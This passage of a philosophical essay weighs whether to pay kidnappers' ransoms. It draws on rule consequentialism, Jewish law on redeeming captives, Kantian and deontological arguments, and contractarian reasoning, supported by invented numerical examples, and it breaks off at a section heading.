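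Ransoms fit the practice conception only in part. Stealing a base is impossible without the rules of baseball, but a person can pay a kidnapper whether or not there is a rule about ransoms, so a mother can sensibly ask whether paying would be best in her case. An official whose government has adopted a no-concessions policy is more like Rawls's judge. The people who make the policy decide whether it should have an exception, and the official has no authority to decide that during a kidnapping.

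Harsanyi (1977), in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, applied decision theory to these disputes. In his best-known example, 1,000 people favour an important measure, 800 people will vote against it, and voting is a minor nuisance. If the supporters are act utilitarians, each will vote only if exactly 800 other supporters seem likely to, since one more vote would decide the result only in that case. Most of them stay at home and the measure fails. If the supporters are rule utilitarians, they have to choose a single strategy for the whole group. "Everybody votes" does more good than "nobody votes", so they all vote and the measure passes.

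The province with ten aid agencies has the same problem if kidnappers would stop only if all ten refused to pay. Each agency may do best by paying, but a shared rule against paying could end the kidnapping.

Harsanyi thought an even greater advantage of rules was their effect on what people expect of one another. He would test an exception to a rule by asking what would happen if everyone knew about it. Captors who knew about an exception for hostages threatened with death would have a reason to make that threat, even though the exception seems humane.

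### Comparing three rules

openDemocracy's *In the name of deterrence*, an article that questions the British policy, sets out the rule-utilitarian case for never paying. If a believable refusal deterred every taker, the government would never actually have to abandon anybody. But takers have kept seizing Americans and Britons despite their governments' refusals, so a fair comparison has to include the hostages whom the rule fails to protect.

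Suppose kidnappers seize 100 people a year when nobody pays, and 75 of them don't go free. Suppose also that if everybody pays, kidnappings rise by 87%, the highest of the Dallas estimates, to 187. If each hostage then has a 19% risk of not going free, about 36 don't. Counting only hostages, "always pay" saves about 39 people a year, even though it nearly doubles the number of kidnappings.

That lead disappears if money from the 187 ransoms causes more than about 39 deaths elsewhere, or 0.21 per ransom. It would also disappear if ransoms explained much less of the difference in release rates. If they explained half of it, each hostage's risk of not going free under payment would be 0.47. About 88 of the 187 would then not go free, compared with 75 under refusal. Paying breaks even if it lowers the risk to about 0.40.

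These totals leave out the harm of captivity to the 87 extra hostages. If being taken hostage is a tenth as bad as dying, the break-even point falls from 0.21 deaths funded per ransom to about 0.16. A smaller rise in kidnappings would favour payment. With a 26% rise, the lowest of the Dallas estimates, paying would remain better until each ransom funded about 0.41 deaths.

So rule consequentialism doesn't by itself yield "never pay". It favours "never pay" on some plausible figures and "always pay" on others.

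Since hostage-takers differ, a rule with conditions might do better than either flat rule. Suppose half of them are gangs that mostly spend the money on themselves, so that each ransom funds 0.02 deaths on average. The other half are armed groups, and each ransom paid to them funds 0.4 deaths. Suppose also that payment raises each kind of kidnapping by 87% and that release rates are the same for both. With these invented figures, the two flat rules do almost equally well.

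| Rule | Kidnappings | Hostages not freed | Deaths funded elsewhere | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 100 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Always pay | 187 | 36 | 39 | 75 |
| Pay gangs but not armed groups | 144 | 55 | 2 | 57 |

The conditional rule does better because hostages come home where ransoms are fairly harmless, and no money is paid where they aren't. But it depends on someone being able to tell gangs from armed groups. Gangs sometimes sell hostages to armed groups or share the money with them, and a desperate family will want to believe it is dealing with ordinary criminals. Suppose payers mistook half the armed groups for gangs, and kidnappings by armed groups rose by half as much as under full payment. The total loss would then be about 68, and the conditional rule would still do better, but by less than half its original margin.

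A good condition is one that payers can check and takers can't easily fake. By that test, a limit on the price is better than a judgement about the taker's character or how much danger the hostage is in. Suppose that the rule allows ransoms of up to $200,000 and that the harm money does is proportional to the amount. If a $1 million ransom funds 0.21 deaths, one of $200,000 funds about 0.04. Let *x* be the share of takers who reject the smaller sum and treat the hostage as if nobody had offered anything. Even if the lower price encouraged just as much kidnapping, the total loss would be

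187 × [0.23(1 − *x*) + 0.75*x*]

This is less than 75 as long as *x* is below about a third, so the limit would do better than both flat rules unless a large minority of takers held out for more.

### The Jewish law on redeeming captives

Jewish communities have had a limit on ransoms since about the year 200, when rabbis compiled the Mishnah, a code of law. It forbids redeeming captives for more than their monetary value, "for the betterment of the world", as *Mishnayos Gittin Perek 4 Mishnah 6* translates it. The same passage forbids helping captives escape.

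The limit restricts one of the strongest duties in Jewish law. The twelfth-century jurist Maimonides wrote that no commandment is greater than redeeming captives, and he put it ahead of feeding and clothing the poor (translated in Sefaria's *Redeeming Captives*). To raise a ransom, a community could sell stones and beams it had bought to build a synagogue, but not a finished synagogue. According to an article in The Jerusalem Post, some authorities also allowed the sale of Torah scrolls, and Rabbi Joseph Kolon compared anyone who needlessly delayed freeing a captive to a murderer.

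Maimonides nevertheless kept the limit on ransom at a captive's worth, so that enemies would not pursue people to capture them. A note in Sefaria's *The Redemption of Captives* explains that this worth meant the price of a comparable servant in a slave market.

The Talmud, which records later rabbis' discussions of the Mishnah, offers two possible reasons for the limit but doesn't settle between them. High ransoms might burden the community, or they might encourage captors. The extract in Sefaria's *פדיון שבויים*, a collection of texts on redeeming captives, then describes Levi bar Darga, who ransomed his daughter for 13,000 gold dinars. If the sages had approved, the limit could hardly apply to a father's own money. But the rabbi Abaye objected that Levi might have acted without their approval.

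Whether a wealthy relative may exceed the limit on ransom depends on the limit's purpose, as Ohr Somayach's *Gittin 44* explains, following the medieval commentator Rashi. If the limit protects communal funds, he may pay whatever he likes out of his own pocket. If it exists to discourage captors, he may not, because his payment would encourage them as much as anyone else's. The Tur, a fourteenth-century code, gives discouraging captors as the reason and forbids even relatives to pay more than a captive's value, according to Sefaria's *Tur, Yoreh Deah 252*.

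*The Ransom Cap* (Dewan, 2026) uses the dispute to model when a limit on ransoms is best. Captors demand varying sums, and a community decides in advance the most it will pay. Its expected loss is the number of captures multiplied by the average loss per capture, counting both the ransoms it pays and the captives it abandons. The number of captures rises with the average payment captors expect.

In this model a complete ban is never the best policy. A community that pays only the smallest demands spends almost nothing and encourages almost no captors, but it gets some captives back. Unlimited payment isn't best either, because relatives will pay more than the captive's return is worth to the community as a whole. If ransoms didn't encourage captors, the right limit would be the value of the captive's return divided by the good that each dollar of communal money could otherwise do. A community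 that valued a captive's return at $3 million, and could do $1.50 worth of good with every dollar, should then pay up to $2 million. The more ransoms encourage captors, the lower the limit should be.

Dewan then assumes that captors can sell their captives as slaves. The best ransom now equals the slave price. Captors accept it because they can't get more elsewhere, and it gives them no more reason to seize people than the slave market already does. Where captives have no resale value, every ransom is pure profit for the captors, and Dewan concludes that a community should refuse to pay.

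That last step isn't justified in the aid worker's case. In this version, a captor who gets no ransom sells the captive, and Dewan doesn't model one who kills her instead. The aid worker may also have a resale price, since kidnappers have sold aid workers to al-Qaeda's North African branch. But a buyer's offer depends on the ransom he hopes to collect, so a limit tied to that price would rise with ransoms and wouldn't restrain them.

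Dewan uses Italy as a warning about flat bans. Unlike Jenkins, he thinks the Italian ban had a large effect. He says kidnappings fell sharply after a 1991 law, but those that still occurred became longer and more violent. He gives no before-and-after figures either.

The rabbis also argued about exceptions. According to Dewan, some medieval authorities allowed a higher price for a Torah scholar or for a captive in mortal danger, but Ramban and Rashba refused. Ramban argued that every captivity endangers life, so an exception for mortal danger would apply to every captive and leave the rule with no effect. A disaster clause that applied to any single hostage would do the same to a modern rule against ransoms. The Radbaz, a later authority, allowed payments above the limit, reasoning that captors seize anyone they can find. Loertscher and Milton reached a similar conclusion about how modern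 jihadists choose their hostages.

The Shulchan Arukh, a sixteenth-century code, lets a man redeem himself at any price. Dewan points out that this makes the rich more attractive targets. If captors could get $200,000 for most people but $1 million for someone allowed to spend his own fortune, they would have a good reason to target him.

The most famous story about the rule concerns Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg, who was held for an enormous ransom in the thirteenth century. According to a Times of Israel blog post by Lehman-Wilzig, he refused to let his community pay because that would encourage more kidnappings, and he died in captivity seven years later. Historians have questioned whether he really refused. If he did, he accepted the rule for himself, but nobody knows whether the aid worker would.

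Nobody knows how well the limit worked, either. Lehman-Wilzig notes that communities sometimes paid heavy ransoms in spite of it. But they taught it for centuries alongside a near-absolute duty to redeem captives, which suggests that the burden of teaching such a rule is bearable. They could also punish overpayment with exclusion from the community, and modern governments have no comparable penalty for a family or a foreign employer.

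### Whether following the rule is rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused rule utilitarians of rule worship because they value a rule only for the good it does, yet keep to it when breaking it would plainly do more good. If the best code forbids all ransoms, a rule consequentialist has to tell the charity to refuse even a perfectly secret ransom that would fund no further harm, although paying would probably save the aid worker.

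Hooker usually replies that the disaster clause prevents the worst results. The clause could justify paying for two hundred hostages, but it doesn't help the aid worker if one death isn't enough to set the rule aside. An exception for secret and harmless ransoms wouldn't help much either. Every payer hopes for secrecy and few can judge the harm, so people would use the exception for many ransoms that were neither secret nor harmless.

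The charge of rule worship rests on a charge of incoherence. If good consequences are the only reason for having rules, refusing to judge individual acts by their consequences looks "rather arbitrary", a phrase that *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes from the philosopher Wiland. Hooker answers that rule consequentialists needn't be trying to produce as much good as possible. They may want above all to act in ways that are impartially defensible, and think that this means following impartially justified rules. They may have come to the theory because it accounts for their convictions about promising, lying and killing better than its rivals do.

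This reply shows that the theory doesn't contradict itself, but it helps less with ransoms than with promises. Most people think that one should keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good, so the theory gains support by agreeing with them. They have no such settled conviction about ransoms, so somebody who doesn't know whether to pay can trust the theory only because it works well in other cases. That may be enough in ordinary cases, where refusing has some chance of protecting others, but it is a weak reason for letting the aid worker die when refusing would protect nobody.

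### Whether the rule collapses into case-by-case judgement

Other critics argue that rule consequentialists have no stable rules. If paying a secret and harmless ransom does more good than refusing, then "never pay, unless the ransom is secret and harmless" looks like a better rule than "never pay". The same reasoning supports an exception for every other case in which paying does more good. Eventually the rule becomes "pay whenever paying does more good", which requires exactly what act consequentialism requires.

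The encyclopedia's reply is that rule consequentialists should compare the results of teaching and accepting rules, not the results of obeying them perfectly. A long list of exceptions takes a lot of effort to teach. It also tempts people to believe that an exception covers them, and leaves everyone else less sure what those people will do.

Hostage-takers also learn the exceptions to a rule against paying ransoms. Suppose kidnapping is profitable only if at least 10% of ransom demands succeed. An exception used only in the 5% of cases where it really applies would not weaken deterrence. But if frightened relatives and officials persuade themselves that it applies to 20% of cases, kidnapping becomes profitable again, and the exception may harm more hostages than it saves.

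This reply is more convincing for families than for experts. A dozen officials who handle every kidnapping of a country's citizens can easily learn a complicated rule, and they are less likely than a parent to be overwhelmed by a single case. The encyclopedia mentions versions of the theory that allow different rules for different groups. Under such a version, the best rule for these officials might have so many conditions that they would come close to judging each case on its merits. But hostage-takers may discover which hostages and threats trigger an exception, so the officials would still need to avoid exceptions that hostage-takers can deliberately trigger.

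### When other people pay

A rule consequentialist chooses a rule by imagining that nearly everybody accepts it. But the aid worker's charity has to decide in a world where many governments, companies and families pay. This is a case of *partial compliance*, in which some people follow a rule and others don't. If the charity alone refuses to pay, it will lose the aid worker without deterring hostage-takers, because somebody else will probably pay.

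Hooker discusses a similar case, in which a rule tells everyone to accept some burden for the sake of the environment, but only one person does. David Lyons objected in 1965 that it would be unfair to demand that one person carry the burden for nothing. Douglas Portmore argued more recently that such a person wouldn't even have sufficient reason to follow the rule. The objection is stronger for ransoms, because the hostage bears most of the burden, not the charity that follows the rule.

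Much depends on whether other payers also refuse. With the figures used to compare the three rules, refusal by everybody does better than payment if each ransom would fund more than 0.21 deaths. If the charity refuses alone and deters nobody, refusal is better only above 0.56 funded deaths, the same threshold as for a single payment that causes no further kidnappings. If the true figure is between 0.21 and 0.56, a rule of refusal would do good if everybody followed it, but would require a charity refusing alone to do more harm than good.

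Even if 90% of people accept the rule, that may not deter kidnappers. At the costs assumed earlier, kidnappers break even if the other 10% pay $1 million each, and they profit if each pays $2 million. The encyclopedia credits the philosopher Holly Smith with the point that a code's value depends on what people who don't accept it do.

Derek Parfit replied to Portmore that the right rules are those that do well at different levels of acceptance. Hooker reports that Parfit thought one of these rules would be not to make sacrifices that "would do no good whatever". This rule deals with the environmental case but doesn't quite cover the charity, because refusing a ransom nearly always does some good by keeping money from the group. The charity would need a clause for refusals that do some good but more harm, and a general clause like that brings the theory back towards act consequentialism.

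In Harsanyi's version, rule utilitarians choose a common strategy for themselves but take everybody else's behaviour as given. If eight of the ten agencies in a province will pay whatever happens, the other two should consider only what their own refusals would achieve, and they may well conclude that they should pay. If all ten reason as rule utilitarians, they should refuse together whenever that would do more good than paying. In practice, it is difficult to find out which agencies really reason this way.

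Agencies could write the condition into their agreement, each promising to refuse to pay once enough of them have signed to make kidnapping unprofitable, and to bargain for the lowest price until then. Dewan's account of Somali piracy suggests that payers can start to coordinate in the middle of a crisis. Ransoms rose while payers in different countries negotiated separately, and stabilised after the London insurance market developed shared procedures and an informal ceiling, though armed guards may also have helped. The insurers had an easier task than aid agencies would have, because they asked shipowners to pay less but never asked them to abandon a crew.

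Until the agencies have such an agreement, the charity would probably do better to follow a rule that allows some ransoms than the rule that would be best if everybody followed it. The charity could pay a ransom that it had bargained down to a fixed limit, unless it had good evidence that the captors would spend the money on killing. It would also have to join any agreement to refuse that had a realistic chance of working. Under this rule, the charity could offer $200,000 for the aid worker but would have to refuse if her captors held out for the full $1 million.

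## Testing payment and refusal against duties and rights

The aid worker could object that judging her ransom by a general rule ignores what the charity owes her in particular, because it hired her and sent her to the province. Deontologists think an objection like hers has force regardless of the total harm from paying or refusing. But the people whom her ransom might help the captors kill can object too, and a deontologist has to answer them.

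### What the charity owes the aid worker

Most people think that somebody who can save a life without sacrificing too much must do so. Special duties add to this general duty of rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on deontology calls them agent-relative, because each one applies to a particular person and need not give anybody else a reason to act. The aid worker's mother may have a duty to find money for the ransom, even though a stranger could refuse to contribute without blame.

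The Conversation's essay on ransoms argues that if a kidnapper credibly threatened to kill the writer's child and a modest ransom would free him, the writer would have to pay. Letting the child die to avoid encouraging other kidnappers might well breach a parent's duty of care. The essay argues that the state has a similar duty to its citizens, citing Hobbes's view that self-preservation is the basic purpose of civil society. It also draws a comparison with jurors, who must acquit a man accused of rape if they reasonably doubt his guilt, even if the verdict might lead to more rapes.

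The comparison with jurors can also be used to defend refusal. An official who applies a no-concessions policy could say that his role rules out making an exception for one hostage, just as a juror's role rules out thinking about later victims. Whether he is right depends on what his role is, which the comparison doesn't establish.

The essay allows several exceptions to the state's duty. A person who goes somewhere dangerous against her government's advice partly forfeits its protection, though less so if the state sent her there. This reasoning gives the aid worker a stronger claim on the charity than on her government. The essay supports paying a reasonable ransom out of decency even where the duty lapses.

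Some deontologists deny that the aid worker has a right to the ransom money. They hold that people have a right not to be used without their consent, and they argue that an enforceable right to aid would let some people use the labour and property of others without their consent. On this view, the family may pay the ransom, but she has no right to it. If the charity promised to look after her when it hired her, however, it would owe her what it promised.

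### Whether refusal uses the hostage

The aid worker might say that the charity is leaving her to die in order to teach kidnappers a lesson. If she is right, the charity seems to treat her merely as a means, which Kant forbade.

The complaint depends on what counts as using someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes an account on which one person uses another when he meets two conditions: he intentionally does something to or with her to achieve an end, and he intends her presence or participation to contribute to that end. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a falling child meets only the first condition, because the spectator is in his way and he would have reached the child sooner without her.

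A charity that refuses to pay an aid worker's ransom in order to keep $1 million from an armed group does not physically act against anyone. Her captivity does not help keep the money from the group, since the charity would also have kept it if she had escaped the night before. Deontologists who base morality on the right against being used say that "using is an action, not a failure to act", so merely declining to help her could not count as using her.

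A refusal meant to build a reputation is harder to defend. The charity can show that it refuses only when somebody makes a demand, and the refusal impresses kidnappers more if the hostage dies as a result, so the hostage's presence serves the charity's purpose.

Warren Quinn, a philosopher who defended the distinction between doing and allowing, imagines that you are on a train, hurrying to save people from drowning, when you see somebody tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run on because you need it to reach the people who are drowning. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, even though you did nothing, because you are using the train's motion for your own purpose. In his view, you would not have killed the person if you had left the train running for some other reason and wouldn't have minded somebody else stopping it.

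We can apply the example to ransoms by asking how the director would react if the aid worker escaped. If the director would be relieved, the refusal wasn't using her, but if the director would be sorry to lose the demonstration, the complaint is fair.

Even then, using someone is wrong only if it treats her *merely* as a means, and philosophers disagree about when that happens. On one reading of Kant, it happens when she couldn't share the end of the person using her. She can't share an end that would defeat a purpose she wouldn't give up, such as getting home to her children. Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg, if the story about him is true, shared the end of discouraging kidnappers.

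Another test is whether she could withhold her consent. A captive can't, but her captors are responsible for that, and the charity could have asked her before she left. But consent may not be enough. The encyclopedia describes a poor mother who agrees to become a rich man's slave so that he will pay for her children's schooling, and many people think he still treats her merely as a means. An aid worker who signs a no-ransom clause because she needs the job is in a similar but milder position.

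A third proposal, from Ronald Green, forbids only uses of people that they "could not also impartially accept". Kerstein (2023), in *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, observes that a healthy person could perhaps impartially accept losing his life so that five others live. The test might therefore permit a surgeon to kill one patient for his organs, and if so, it gives little reason to object to refusing a ransom.

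The refuser can also reply that the taker is the one using people. He uses the aid worker to put pressure on the charity, and he uses the charity's concern for her to get money. By refusing, the charity declines to be used. This explains why giving in feels degrading, but it is a weak reason to refuse. Somebody who hands his wallet to a mugger lets the mugger use him and does nothing wrong. In a kidnapping, the hostage also bears the consequences if the refuser protects his own dignity.

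### Doing, allowing and enabling

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished four ways someone can be involved in a sequence of events that ends in harm. She counted starting the sequence, or sustaining it when it would otherwise have stopped, as doing harm. She counted enabling the harm by removing a barrier that would have stopped it, or failing to prevent it, as allowing harm.

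Refusing the ransom allows the aid worker's death. Foot and Quinn both thought that allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it, because our rights against interference are stronger than our rights to be helped. Quinn argued that if others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would belong to the community rather than to him.

James Rachels tried to show that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. Quinn answered that killing takes more to justify than letting die, but that letting someone die without justification can be just as bad. On this view, a charity that refuses to pay because it wants to protect its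 bank balance, and so lets the aid worker die, can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't kill her. A charity that refuses in order to save several other people has a justification, although the same reason would not have allowed it to shoot her.

Stopping somebody else from paying differs from refusing to pay. Frances Kamm points out that a person whom we let die loses only the life that she would have had with our help. That is true of the aid worker if the charity keeps its own money, but not if a government blocks a transfer from her family, since she could have lived without the government's help. On Kamm's account, the government then needs a justification closer to the kind required for killing. Foot might still class blocking the transfer as enabling, and so as a way of allowing the death.

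Paying is an action, and if it keeps a group operating that was about to run out of money, it looks like sustaining a harmful sequence, which Foot lists as a way of doing harm. But the group's members still have to decide to attack somebody, and many deontologists hold that a person who merely helps another to do evil does not cause the evil himself. The encyclopedia's article on deontology gives the case of a man whom terrorists order to drive them to a place where they can kill a policeman. If they will otherwise kill his family, he is not categorically forbidden to drive them, although he still may not kill the policeman himself.

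Someone who accepts that verdict should find it easier to excuse the payer, who usually doesn't know whom the group will attack or whether the money will make a difference. But the verdict is open to doubt, and it means only that good enough consequences can justify the driving, and avoiding a beating would not be nearly good enough.

The hostage-taker is the murderer, and his free choice therefore reduces the payer's responsibility without removing it. The payer's remaining responsibility seems to depend on how clearly he foresaw the later crimes, how much he contributed to them, and what would have happened to the hostage if he had refused. The hostage-taker's choice also reduces a refuser's responsibility, but a refuser can less easily claim ignorance because the hostage-taker has told him what will happen.

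The payer can't escape blame just because another donor would have supplied the money. In an example from Frances Howard-Snyder, an SS officer named Franz tortures a man to death. Franz is no less guilty because his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time if Franz had stayed at home. Paying a ransom contributes to a wrong much less directly than torturing someone does, but the example shows how a person can share in a wrong that would have happened without him.

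### Kant's two tests

To apply Kant's universal-law test, you consider whether you could will that everybody act on your maxim, the principle behind your action. Kant used the test to condemn borrowing money on a false promise to repay. If everyone did so, nobody would believe such promises, and the borrower's plan would fail.

Suppose the charity's maxim is to pay whatever frees an innocent person in its care. If everybody adopted it, kidnapping would become common and ransoms would rise, but paying would still bring hostages home. The maxim therefore doesn't defeat itself as a maxim of making false promises does. It is less clear whether anyone could *want* such a world, since a captive has good reason to want it and a traveller who has not been kidnapped has good reason not to.

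Refusing to pay deters kidnapping better when more people refuse. But another of Kant's examples raises a difficulty. A man resolves never to help others in need, and Kant thought nobody could will this as a universal law, because everyone may need help some day. If the maxim of refusal is "I will not ransom people who depend on me", it seems to fail for the same reason. If it is "I will protect people from kidnapping by giving kidnappers nothing", it seems to pass. Both maxims can describe the same refusal, and the charity can't use Kant's test to choose between them.

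Kant's standard counts fairly clearly against Critchley's proposal that governments should condemn ransoms in public and pay them in secret. That policy works only as long as kidnappers believe what governments say. If every government followed it, kidnappers would believe none of them and the public refusals would achieve nothing, just as false promises would achieve nothing if everyone made them. Anyone who relies on this result has to accept that Kant's standard may forbid a lie that would have saved four hostages.

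Kant's other test, the humanity formula, requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. In *Paying for hostages' release involves moral risks*, the philosopher Blake applies it to President Biden's agreement to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian funds in exchange for five American prisoners. Kant thought that people differ in kind from goods such as money, so giving up money for their freedom may have been right. But Blake thinks the long-term moral harms of such deals often matter even more.

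The formula does rule out refusing to pay because of the expense. In 2016 an extremist group in the Philippines beheaded Robert Hall, a Canadian, after his government would not pay $16.6 million. In MercatorNet's *Is it ethical to pay ransoms?*, Margaret Somerville writes that refusing to rescue a known person because it costs too much puts a price on human life. But she distinguishes this from refusing a ransom, because that refusal is meant to protect other lives. When lives are at stake on both sides, the formula requires a government to treat everyone as an end but doesn't determine whom it should save.

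A government that refuses to pay may still have duties to the aid worker. Kant held that a person can wrong others without using them, for example by showing them contempt. An official who rightly refuses to pay can still fail the aid worker by ignoring her mother's calls or by giving up on every other way of getting her home.

### Howard's argument against paying

The argument against most ransoms in Jeffrey Howard's *Kidnapped* (2017) has four steps:

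1. A state's duty to protect its citizens from murder gives it a *defeasible* obligation to pay, one that a strong enough consideration can override.
2. The added risk to other citizens abroad is not strong enough.
3. Complicity in the serious injustices that the ransom funds is strong enough.
4. So paying is wrong, unless the state can offset its contribution.

The first step stretches the idea of protection. States normally protect people from murderers by policing and punishing them, not by meeting their demands. But no police force can reach the aid worker, and a ransom may be the only protection left. A government that would risk soldiers' lives to rescue her can hardly deny that it is responsible for protecting her. The step is plausible, but only as long as the obligation is defeasible, because the government has the same duty to citizens who have not yet been kidnapped.

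That makes the second step look surprising, but one way to defend it is to compare people's complaints one at a time. Suppose 100,000 citizens work abroad and a ransom leads, on average, to four more of them being kidnapped, each with a 0.19 chance of not going free. On average, the ransom then loses 0.76 lives and saves 0.56, so the total counts against paying. But each of those citizens faces an extra risk of less than one in 130,000, while the aid worker's risk falls from 0.75 to 0.19, so none of them has a complaint as serious as hers. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which is based on principles that people could not reasonably reject, encourages this kind of comparison.

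The weakness is that the risk will eventually fall on particular people. The next hostage will be in as much danger as the aid worker is now, and she can say that her own government helped to put her there. Blake cites the medical ethicist Dan Brock, who saw no moral difference between the death of a known person and a statistical death in the future. If Brock is right, the government can't discount the later deaths because it doesn't yet know the victims' names. The small individual risks also add up when a government pays repeatedly, so the second step is easier to accept for one ransom than for a policy. Howard's step concerns citizens, but The Spectator also discusses what a state owes to foreigners endangered by its payments. They can complain as much as citizens can, and they can't expect that state to ransom them in return.

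One could argue for the third step by distinguishing rights against interference from rights to help. A villager living near the group can demand that a foreign government not pay for the weapons that may kill him, whereas the aid worker can demand only that it help her. If the villager's right is stronger, it could override hers even though her danger is more certain.

But if contributing to murder is so serious, Howard needs a reason to treat encouraging kidnapping more leniently, since both harms depend on a hostage-taker's free choice. A possible reason is that a ransom gives the hostage-taker the *means* for an attack but only a *motive* for another kidnapping. A man who wears an expensive watch may tempt a mugger, but he isn't complicit in the mugging as someone who hands the mugger a knife would be. This supports Howard's ranking for a single payment. A government with a settled practice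 of paying is less like the man with the watch, because it is close to offering a standing reward for kidnapping its citizens, and people who offer rewards for crimes usually share the blame for them.

A second difficulty is that the government pays under threat and hopes that the attacks never happen. Deontologists who would let the man drive the terrorists may say that the government can also justify its contribution by the life it saves. They must then weigh complicity against that life, and complicity is more serious in some cases than in others. Paying $10 million to a group at war is far worse than paying $200,000 to a gang that buys cars with it. In The New York Review of Books, Critchley calls European governments' dealings with terrorist organisations complicity but still argues for paying.

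The complicity objection has an advantage over the argument from what ransoms fund because it doesn't need an estimate of how many deaths the money causes. A government, like Franz, may share in a wrong that would have happened anyway. But the objection is least attractive when the captors are so rich that another $1 million changes nothing. Refusing then protects nobody, and the aid worker dies so that her government can avoid complicity. The encyclopedia reports that many critics find a "narcissistic flavor" in moral theories that put so much weight on the agent's own purity, and in this case the critics seem right.

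Howard's exception for offsetting raises the question of what could make up for funding an injustice. Blake says a state that pays must do what it can to mitigate the harm, above all by making a significant effort to prevent further hostage-taking. Suppose the ransom would fund 0.2 deaths on average in the villages around the group's base, and the government could prevent one death there for every $1 million it spent protecting the villagers. It could offset the expected harm for $200,000. If the spending lowered each villager's risk by as much as the ransom raised it, none of them would be in greater danger than before.

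Spending the $200,000 on vaccines in another country would not answer the villagers' objection in the way that spending it on them would, even if it saved more lives. A surgeon can't make up for killing one patient by curing two others, and a deontologist who accepts that should want the offset to reach the people whom the ransom endangers. Money that the government already owed them shouldn't count either. Recovering the ransom before the group spends it would be better still, because it would leave much less harm to offset.

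The exception applies because complicity overrides the obligation to pay, so the obligation seems to return if a government can offset its contribution to the harm. A government that could pay and protect the villagers would have to do both, unless the combined cost was too high.

The argument also depends on what the captors demand. MacIntosh (2016), in *Should Terrorists Negotiate With Us?*, argues that terrorists sometimes have just grievances and that a concession can give people what justice already required. If captors demanded the release of prisoners a government was holding unlawfully, releasing them would end an injustice without funding another, though it might encourage more kidnapping.

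### Choosing a policy before anyone is taken

The aid worker knows she is the hostage, so she has every reason to want her government to pay, while a voter who never travels has little reason to care. In *Reason and Morals in Hostage Negotiations*, Finkelstein (2016) tries to remove this bias by asking whether people who are setting up a new society, and don't yet know who will be taken hostage, would allow or ban negotiation with hostage-takers. This approach is *contractarian*, which means that it justifies a policy by showing that rational people would agree to it.

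Finkelstein simplifies the case by assuming that kidnappers want only money, nearly always release hostages after payment, and almost certainly kill those whose ransom is not paid. She also assumes that a ban on paying ransom would deter nearly all kidnappers. A utilitarian would then probably support the ban. A rational individual might not, because being held by people who will kill him when he could have bought his freedom is so grave an evil that he may want to keep the option of paying, even if he will probably never need it.

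Invented figures show what he would be choosing between. Suppose that out of a million people abroad, kidnappers seize five a year under a ban and kill them all. If ransoms are allowed, they seize 100 and release them all. If he wants only to avoid being killed, he will choose to allow ransoms. If he also thinks being taken hostage is a tenth as bad as being killed, he will count a yearly loss equivalent to 10 deaths with ransoms and 5.5 under the ban, and will choose the ban.

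Someone with an equal chance of being anybody, who weighted each outcome by its probability, would make the same calculation as a utilitarian. Harsanyi argued that people choosing a social contract would choose utilitarianism. To reach a different result, Finkelstein's chooser has to give the worst outcome extra weight or know something about his own chance of needing a ransom. But she also asks for unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement, which gives frequent travellers a kind of veto they wouldn't have in a utilitarian sum.

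Finkelstein then offers what she thinks could be a decisive reason against the ban. A society can often achieve the same deterrence by raising the penalty for kidnapping, which would leave victims free to buy their release. She assumes that penalties can always go higher, but her example also assumes weak law enforcement and little chance of prosecution. Doubling a sentence does little to deter a kidnapper who expects never to stand trial. Her argument therefore suits a country with good police better than the province where the group is holding the aid worker.

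The choice also depends on who takes part. Potential hostages choosing alone can ignore what the ransoms pay for, but participants who might be villagers near an armed group will want to know how many deaths each ransom causes. On the figures used to compare general rules, participants who wanted only the best chance of surviving would reject payment once each ransom caused about 0.21 deaths on average. Finkelstein's society has one government and its citizens, so she leaves out many of the people with the strongest objection to paying.

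A hypothetical agreement doesn't bind people the way a real one would. The aid worker never sat in Finkelstein's assembly and can say that she would have voted the other way. But the charity could ask its staff to choose a policy before posting them abroad, when none of them knows who will be taken. If they chose refusal after a frank discussion of the risks, the charity would have a better answer to the aid worker's complaint than any thought experiment.

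### Whether the numbers count

Suppose the charity knew that the aid worker would die if it refused and that two other people would die if it paid. Most of the arguments for refusal assume that two deaths are worse than one. John Taurek challenged that assumption in 1977. On Taurek's view, no one suffers the combined loss of two lives, because each person can lose only their own. The total therefore gives the charity no reason to prefer saving the larger group.

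On Taurek's view, the aid worker's mother wouldn't have to excuse herself for saving one person rather than two. But the view is hard to accept in other cases. Most people think it is better, and not just permissible, for a bystander to turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one. Taurek's view implies that it isn't better, and that there would be nothing wrong with turning a trolley away from one worker and towards five.

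Few deontologists accept this. Many would save the larger group to recognise the importance of each extra person in it. If the charity would make the same choice whether paying killed one person or two, the second person could reasonably complain that her life had made no difference to the decision. Others would toss a coin, or hold a lottery that gives each group a chance in proportion to its size. In the lottery, the aid worker would have a one-in-three chance of a ransom.

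Lotteries are better suited to choosing which drowning people to rescue than to deciding whether to pay ransoms, because the chance of payment affects how many people are kidnapped, while the chance of rescue doesn't affect how many people are at risk of drowning. If everyone facing a ransom demand decided by coin toss, the chance of payment would be five times what kidnappers need to break even at the costs assumed earlier. The lottery would therefore lead to more kidnappings, even though it is meant to be fair to future victims.

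Counting lives also does not settle how to weigh lesser harms. Many later hostages will come home if somebody pays for them, so much of what refusal prevents is captivity rather than death. The Spectator asks whether it is right to let one hostage die to spare more people the "less bad" stress of being kidnapped. A deontologist can believe that two deaths outweigh one and still deny that any number of headaches could outweigh a death. Months in a cell under threat of death are much closer to dying than a headache is, so it would be hard to deny that enough captivities could outweigh one death, but nobody has a principled way of saying how many.

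### Where a duty gives way

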